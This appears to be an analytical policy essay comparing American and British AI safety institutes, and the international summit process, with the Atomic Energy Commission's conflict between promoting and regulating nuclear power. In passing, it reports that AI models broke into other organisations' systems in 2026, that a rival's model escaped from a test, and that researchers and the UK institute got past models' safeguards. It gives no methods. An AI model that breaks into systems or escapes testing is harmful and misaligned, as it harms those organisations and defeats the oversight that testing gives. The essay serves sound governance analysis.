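Ó hÉigeartaigh has the best reply to this defence. The UN, the OECD and the G20 were already discussing inclusion and development when Britain started the series, and the Bletchley summit was unusual in concentrating on the most dangerous capabilities. Once the Paris summit moved to other subjects, few senior politicians were meeting to discuss those dangers. Yet he did not want India to combine all the subjects again, because he thought a mixed agenda would produce weak results on every one. He wanted a separate process for security, led by governments with technical expertise. That division of labour seems sensible, but it depends on someone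 being willing to run the security process.

### The institutes' network

A small version of that process already existed. In Seoul the leaders had agreed to build an international network of publicly backed institutes that would exchange test methods and information about models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. China was not a member. By the Paris summit it had formed its own association, with testing centres in Beijing and Shanghai, and its experts came to Paris to ask for cooperation.

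In December 2025 the network's members also dropped the word "safety" from its name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fairly describes their work together, which is mostly comparing ways of testing. Their joint testing had continued after the change of mood in Paris, and in July 2025 they published an exercise on AI agents. A year later the American and British institutes were still working together when they assessed the hacking abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3, though this was not a project of the whole network.

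Technical cooperation therefore survived better than the political declarations. It is also easier to sustain, because specialists can agree on how to run a test while their governments disagree about what to do with the result. For the same reason, the network cannot replace a political agreement.

### The return of risk in late 2026

Governments began to talk about severe risks again in the autumn of 2026, after several companies admitted that summer that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Macron, whose own summit had given safety little prominence, sponsored the call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signatories promised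 outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Call sets no deadlines and no common limit on acceptable risk, and the words "where appropriate" let each company decide when an outsider may test its model. The promise to share alerts could be more useful, since a laboratory that hears how a rival's model escaped from a test can check its own systems the same day, but it will work poorly if two of the largest developers stay out.

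Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). No government has to act on the request. The UN had already arranged a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, due to open in Geneva in July 2026. DFRLab had asked that spring, in *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), whether New Delhi's declaration would influence those talks or become a ceremonial footnote. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

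The Manchester Compact is the agreement that Burnham wants from Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover the principles he set out to MPs on 30 November, including independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. In early December it was still a plan without signatories. Its advantage over the Paris Call is that the United States and China both belong to the G20. But G20 agreements have no legal force, and the group works by consensus, so either country could block or weaken the text. The United States refused to sign in Paris but signed in New Delhi, where the text committed it to nothing. It would probably not sign a compact that required independent checks, unless the administration, which has itself turned towards testing, is now willing to do this with other countries.

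## How far the comparison with the Atomic Energy Commission holds

The AEC and the AI institutes had to judge the dangers of a technology that their governments wanted to succeed. The table applies the five signs of drift to each body at two dates. For the AEC, these are 1956, when it approved the experimental reactor in Michigan, and 1973, its last full year before Congress voted to break it up.

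| Body and year | Written mandate | Legal powers | Money and staff | Tests and publication | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1956 | Promote and regulate | Could refuse a licence | New safety staff, no research of their own | Withheld its advisers' report on the Michigan reactor | Same commissioners promoted and licensed |
| AEC, 1973 | Promote and regulate | Could refuse a licence | Regulatory budget rising fast | Held long public hearings on emergency cooling | Separate director of regulation, same commissioners |
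| US institute, 2024 | Test models, support safety standards | None | About $10 million | Reported weak safeguards in an American model | Office inside the Commerce Department |
| US institute, 2026 | Test models, oppose foreign rules, support US dominance | None | About $10 million, 30 staff | Evaluations of individual Chinese models only | No permanent director, informal reporting to the White House |
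| UK institute, 2024 | Test for severe risks and social harms | None | Over 30 technical staff | Published results on models in public use | Inside the science department |
| UK institute, 2026 | Severe risks and crime, bias dropped | None | Over 100 technical staff | Reported that it broke every tested system's safeguards | In the Cabinet Office, beside officials promoting AI |

The AEC had the worst starting position because the law required it to promote nuclear power. By 1973 its mandate was the same but its conduct had improved. Since 1961 its regulatory staff had reported directly to the commissioners, instead of through the general manager who ran the rest of the agency. The AEC had also spent more than a year publicly debating emergency cooling for reactors.

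The American institute moved the other way. It gained promotional duties, stopped publishing evaluations of individual American models, and came under closer White House control. Its funding seems to have changed little. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025), a wiki page, puts its initial budget at $10 million. Congress allowed up to $10 million for 2026. Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’* (CNN, summer 2026) puts annual funding at less than $15 million and the staff at roughly 30.

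The British institute has clearly drifted only in the range of subjects it covers, which is narrower than it was. It has more than tripled its technical staff and still publishes results that companies might dislike.

The choice of dates makes the AEC look better than it was. In 1965 it was hiding its accident study and letting the industry comment on the drafts. The first date used for the American institute also favors it, because 2024 was its only full year under the administration that created it.

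### A race as the reason for speed

In 1956 many members of Congress feared that other countries were overtaking the United States in nuclear power, and Democrats on the Joint Committee wanted the government to build reactors itself. *Insuring Against Catastrophe*, a chapter of the history *Controlling the Atom*, quotes Chet Holifield's demand for "a crash effort of the Government". The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, believed private companies would build reactors sooner.

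At a budget hearing on 28 June, Representative Clarence Cannon complained that the country was losing its lead and that the private company planning the Michigan reactor showed no intention of building it. Strauss answered that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he would attend the ceremony. The AEC had not yet decided whether to allow the reactor. It issued the construction permit on 4 August.

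Speed also came up when the commissioners voted. Commissioner Harold Vance acknowledged that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit until it was satisfied about safety, but he said that waiting for that assurance "might delay a very important program".

According to Gold, competition with China has been a big reason for Washington's reluctance to set rules for AI. In the AEC's time as well as now, rivalry meant officials could treat a delay as a loss to the whole country rather than only to a company. But rivalry has affected the two bodies differently. It pushed the AEC to approve a particular reactor before it had the evidence. The American institute doesn't approve anything, but rivalry has changed its work, which now includes evaluating Chinese models and resisting foreign regulation.

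Rivalry can also be a reason for more testing. In Sy and Hudgins, *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, the journalist Amrith Ramkumar explains that many people in Washington expected Chinese companies to have similar hacking tools soon, if they did not have them already. That expectation helped persuade officials that they needed to examine American models before release.

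Guerra and Khlaaf write that AI companies' claims that they urgently need electricity have put "unprecedented pressure" on nuclear regulators to reconsider established safety principles, including the rule that radiation doses should be as low as reasonably achievable.

### Promotion by the parent body

The AEC's commissioners ran the reactor development programme and also voted on licences. Their safety staff could not run their own experiments, so in 1956 they got most of their information from the development division, the applicant and outside advisers. A similar dependence later left the regulators without the emergency cooling tests they needed.

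The American institute's superiors have promotional aims too, and they have used their authority over it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made opposing foreign regulation one of its duties. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. The officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the institute.

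A White House official said the move would bring the institute's leaders closer to decisions about AI, after problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. That may be true, but Kratsios had argued against international structures that might slow innovation, and Cairncross was reportedly one of the officials who told the institute to stop publishing. As at the AEC, people with other goals could decide what the safety specialists worked on and what the public learned, so the comparison holds for both cause and effect, at least in the United States.

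The British institute's resemblance to the Atomic Energy Commission is so far mostly superficial. The institute now works alongside officials who promote AI, but there is no good evidence that ministers have softened any of its results.

A department that promotes an industry may also act against one of its companies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed the export restrictions that made Anthropic withdraw two models.

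### The 1956 report and the halted AI evaluations

The Michigan reactor was a fast breeder designed to produce 100 megawatts. Liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water, would carry away the heat. The site was about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's own experimental breeder in Idaho produced only 1.7 megawatts, and part of its core had melted during a test in November 1955.

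The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reported on 6 June 1956 that there was "insufficient information" to give assurance that the Michigan reactor could run "without public hazard". It wanted many more experiments and doubted that they would produce enough data by the time the company planned to start the reactor.

The AEC did not publish this letter. One commissioner, Thomas Murray, read its conclusions to Cannon's subcommittee on 29 June, hoping to get more money for research. When Senator Clinton Anderson, chairman of the Joint Committee, asked for the full text, the AEC sent it with a request to keep it "administratively confidential". The committee returned the letter. The AEC refused to give it to the governor of Michigan.

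The agency argued that advisers would lose their independence if it released their advice, and that outsiders would misread a letter written partway through a negotiation. On 1 August the commissioners approved the permit three to one. Murray, who voted against it, asked for the press release to mention the split vote, but the others refused.

The commissioners did not simply ignore their experts. The company had promised to do many of the experiments the committee wanted, and the permit allowed it to build the reactor but not to run it. The committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, told his colleagues that he found the result satisfactory for the time being. But people living near the site could not judge any of this for themselves, because the AEC had withheld the experts' reasons.

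The American institute's silence in 2026 looks similar. Gold reports that the White House asked it to delete its May announcement of new testing agreements because the announcement would conflict with an executive order that Trump planned to sign. Officials then told the institute to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of interagency meetings. The administration finished its rules for voluntary testing in August but had not released them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* (2026).

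In both 1956 and 2026, the public had to trust officials without seeing the evidence. The reasons for the secrecy were less similar. The AEC is known to have withheld an unfavourable report about a reactor it was about to approve, but nobody outside the government knows whether the AI institute had an unfavourable finding to hide. Security is also a better justification for secrecy in AI, since nobody could have misused doubts about a reactor that did not yet exist.

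Congress had better ways to get information about the AEC in 1956 than it has for the AI institute today. The law required the AEC to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed", and a dissenting commissioner went to see Anderson on the day he testified. The AI institute has no founding statute that could impose such a duty, and it has a single acting head rather than a commission. According to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share results from the new classified cyber tests with developers and researchers.

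### Can a tester without powers have a dual mandate?

The institute has no power to stop an AI model, though other parts of the American government do. In June 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5. The administration quickly imposed export restrictions on the company. Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off every user of Fable 5 and the more advanced Mythos 5. It also argued that other models could do the same things, and many cybersecurity experts who had seen the research agreed, according to Ramkumar. The two sides later settled the dispute, and Anthropic restored access.

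A warning from another company led to that decision, not a published finding by the institute, and officials acted on the warning within days. Officials can therefore block a model without the government's own testers, and nobody is obliged to act if those testers find a serious danger. The AEC did both jobs itself, so a safety objection at least had to be answered before the commissioners voted.

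A body that regulates nothing can still have a conflict between assessing a technology and promoting it, although this is not strictly a dual mandate. The conflict affects the body's findings instead of licences.

The AI institutes resemble the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards more closely than they resemble the AEC itself. The committee could advise against a reactor but not prevent one, and its 1956 letter became a public issue only because Murray disclosed part of it. The American institute is in a worse position than the committee in one respect, because since June 2025 it has had a duty to help its industry grow, which the committee did not have.

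A body without powers can still become less effective. Its specialists can leave, officials can narrow the subjects it studies or stop it from publishing, and companies can withhold their models, as Anthropic reportedly did with the British institute in September 2026. If outsiders think it favours domestic companies, they will trust even its accurate results less.

These losses are hard to detect. If an AI institute chooses not to test an American model's safeguards, it issues no formal decision that anyone can challenge, and outsiders may never learn that it considered the test. By contrast, the AEC's decision on the Michigan reactor produced hundreds of pages of public documents and a permit that critics could attack, and opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant could take the agency to court over its licensing rules.

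### Different laws, owners and directions

Only Congress could remove the AEC's duty to promote nuclear power, whereas a later commerce secretary could withdraw the American AI institute's promotional duties in a press statement. This makes the conflict between promotion and safety at the institute easier to remove, but also easier to bring back.

A law like the one that created the NRC in 1974 might protect an AI agency less than it once protected the NRC. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have put new limits on the independence and expertise of federal agencies. It proposes that Congress create a clearinghouse to accredit private auditors and assign them to AI companies. This would fix a weakness of the White House Accord, under which companies choose their own auditors. But the clearinghouse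 would still be a federal body, so a president might pressure it too.

The AEC owned laboratories and test reactors, and the Michigan company depended on data from the agency's experimental breeders. AI companies, by contrast, own their models, and the institutes see only what the companies supply. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, lists this contrast between state control and private industry among the differences that limit the comparison.

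The contrast in ownership is weaker for nuclear power than for nuclear weapons. A private company planned to build, own and run the Michigan reactor, and Strauss told Cannon's subcommittee that the company had already spent $8 million of its own money. Ownership matters more for explaining why officials neglect safety. In the 1960s the AEC cut safety research partly to pay for its own breeder programme. The AI institutes have no product of their own, so if officials hide a result to help the industry, they are helping particular companies. Regulatory capture is therefore a more plausible explanation for AI than for the AEC's research cuts, although it would still require evidence that the companies had caused the change.

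That could change if governments acquire a larger stake in AI. The US government is already a customer of Anthropic, and Sy and Hudgins describe the government as "potentially a future shareholder". If the government partly owned an AI company, officials who tested that company's models would have an interest much closer to the AEC's.

The AEC and the American institute also moved in opposite directions. The AEC gave its regulators a separate director in 1961 and moved them to another building two years later. Schlesinger's reforms and the break-up followed. The ages of the two industries may explain the difference. Schlesinger told the nuclear industry in 1971 that it was close to maturity and no longer needed the agency's protection. The AI industry may be at an earlier stage, with separation still to come.

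Some events of 2026, including the return of government testing and the House committee's vote to establish the American institute in law, support the idea that time will correct the AI institutes. But the AEC changed largely because outsiders could force it to. Courts could overturn its rules, opponents could question its experts at licensing hearings, and the Joint Committee could demand its papers. The AI institutes face much weaker versions of these pressures, so there is little reason to assume that time alone will be enough.

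### How other writers use nuclear history

Writers on AI more often choose nuclear bodies other than the Atomic Energy Commission as models. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, while the UN's António Guterres proposed an equivalent of the IAEA. Altman's suggestion would copy the regulator that Congress created in 1974 and skip the preceding twenty years, when the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Hatz finds that work on domestic safety regulation is a relatively new part of the literature, and that several writers in this area want a single outside body with a clear mandate to audit AI companies or respond to incidents.

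Writers who mention the AEC may have different parts of it in mind. OODA Loop rejects an "Atomic Energy Commission model" in which the government would own AI infrastructure and companies would operate it. The AEC's laboratories worked roughly like that, but from 1954 utilities could own their nuclear power plants. Rejecting government ownership therefore does not settle whether a government should license a privately owned technology.

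Hatz reports that Law and Ho, in their article on the IAEA's dual mission of promotion and control, point out that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material and doubt that AI governance should copy any single institution. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, which Hatz wrote with a co-author, describes the bargain that led to the IAEA, in which countries would accept international oversight and limits on weapons in exchange for peaceful nuclear technology. The AEC did not need such a bargain, because American companies already had to obey its safety rules.

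An AI institute that gives companies expert advice in return for access to their models therefore resembles the IAEA more than the AEC. This is a reasonable defence of some promotional work, but not of a duty to resist foreign regulation, which gives the institute no extra access. The bargain also needs a limit that inspectors can check. Hatz and the co-author note that AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material, and that reliably verifying the safety of an advanced model is very difficult. The nuclear bargain had such a limit and still helped some countries towards weapons.

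Another reason for caution comes from the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, whose *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* explains that Eisenhower's proposal for the IAEA was also meant to make nuclear technology acceptable despite its risks and to shape the new world order. States that build safety institutions often want to lead the field as well, so the American and British governments' ambitions to lead in AI do not by themselves show that their institutes drifted.

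Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, praise the AEC's founding arrangements more directly. In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), they credit the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 with helping America commercialise nuclear technology safely while competing with the Soviet Union. They want similarly clear, central federal rules for AI that encourage commercial development, and cite the AEC as an example of a single federal regulator.

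Clear national rules could help companies that would otherwise have to follow dozens of state laws, but the AEC is an awkward example. Two years after the 1954 Act, Anderson and Holifield, both strong supporters of nuclear power, proposed dividing the agency. Congress later abolished it but kept federal licensing, so central rules evidently do not require one agency to handle both promotion and safety. The 1954 Act also required companies to obtain permission before they built or ran a reactor. A similar requirement for AI would be far stricter than any AI rule the American government has adopted.

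Others argue that a serious accident would set back AI, as accidents set back nuclear power. An article in Just Security made this argument in March 2025 in defence of the American institute, which then faced large staff cuts. The think tank CNAS (2025) also published the article. The article cites a statistical analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction worldwide. After Chernobyl, countries were over 90 per cent less likely to build nuclear plants than before. The article concludes that testing protects innovation, because a disaster could bring much heavier regulation.

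Orders for new reactors in the United States had collapsed in 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, so accidents explain less of the American decline than the article suggests. Three Mile Island may have prevented a recovery, and accidents clearly changed policy in some other countries.

The argument can also encourage secrecy. If the main purpose of safety work is to protect public support for a technology, an official with an alarming result has a reason to hide it. The AEC's leaders withheld the 1965 accident figures partly because they feared that opponents would use them against nuclear power. Testing to prevent accidents is still worthwhile, above all because it protects the people who would be hurt.

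The break-ins by AI models in the summer of 2026 were a small test of the prediction. They led to the Accord and to more demands for regulation, but companies kept releasing new models. A disaster that killed people might provoke a very different reaction.

### Were AI safety institutions built faster?

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Röhrlich notes that the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build after the Second World War. Judging by these dates, AI governance seems to have moved much faster than nuclear governance did.

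The American institute had a new name and new promotional duties 19 months after its founding, and the British institute dropped "safety" from its name after 15 months. By contrast, 18 years passed between August 1956, when Anderson and Holifield first called for dividing the AEC, and October 1974, when President Ford signed the law that did it.

These periods measure different things. Congress took eighteen years to correct a known fault in a powerful regulator, whereas the American institute, which had no legal powers, kept its original purpose for nineteen months. The comparison shows that an institution created by announcement can change as quickly as it appeared, but it does not show that nuclear regulation was slower to begin.

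A better comparison is how long it took to create a body that could refuse permission. In late 1951, the AEC's experimental breeder became the first reactor to produce electricity. Less than three years later, in 1954, Congress let private companies own reactors and required them to get licences. Four years after ChatGPT's release, neither the United States nor Britain had an agency that licensed advanced AI models.

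This comparison is not entirely fair to AI. Nuclear power began as a government monopoly, so the 1954 licences let companies into a field that had been closed to them, whereas an AI licence would restrict what companies can already do. AI research also began long before ChatGPT, though counting from an earlier date would make AI regulation look slower.

Some of what governments built in 2023 has survived the drift. The American institute still has specialists and agreements with five major developers, and the British one has grown. Whether the institutes are evidence of fast progress depends on what they can still do, including whether they can publish an unwelcome result about a domestic company. By that measure, Britain has kept most of what it built, while the United States has kept much of its testing but little of its public reporting on American models.
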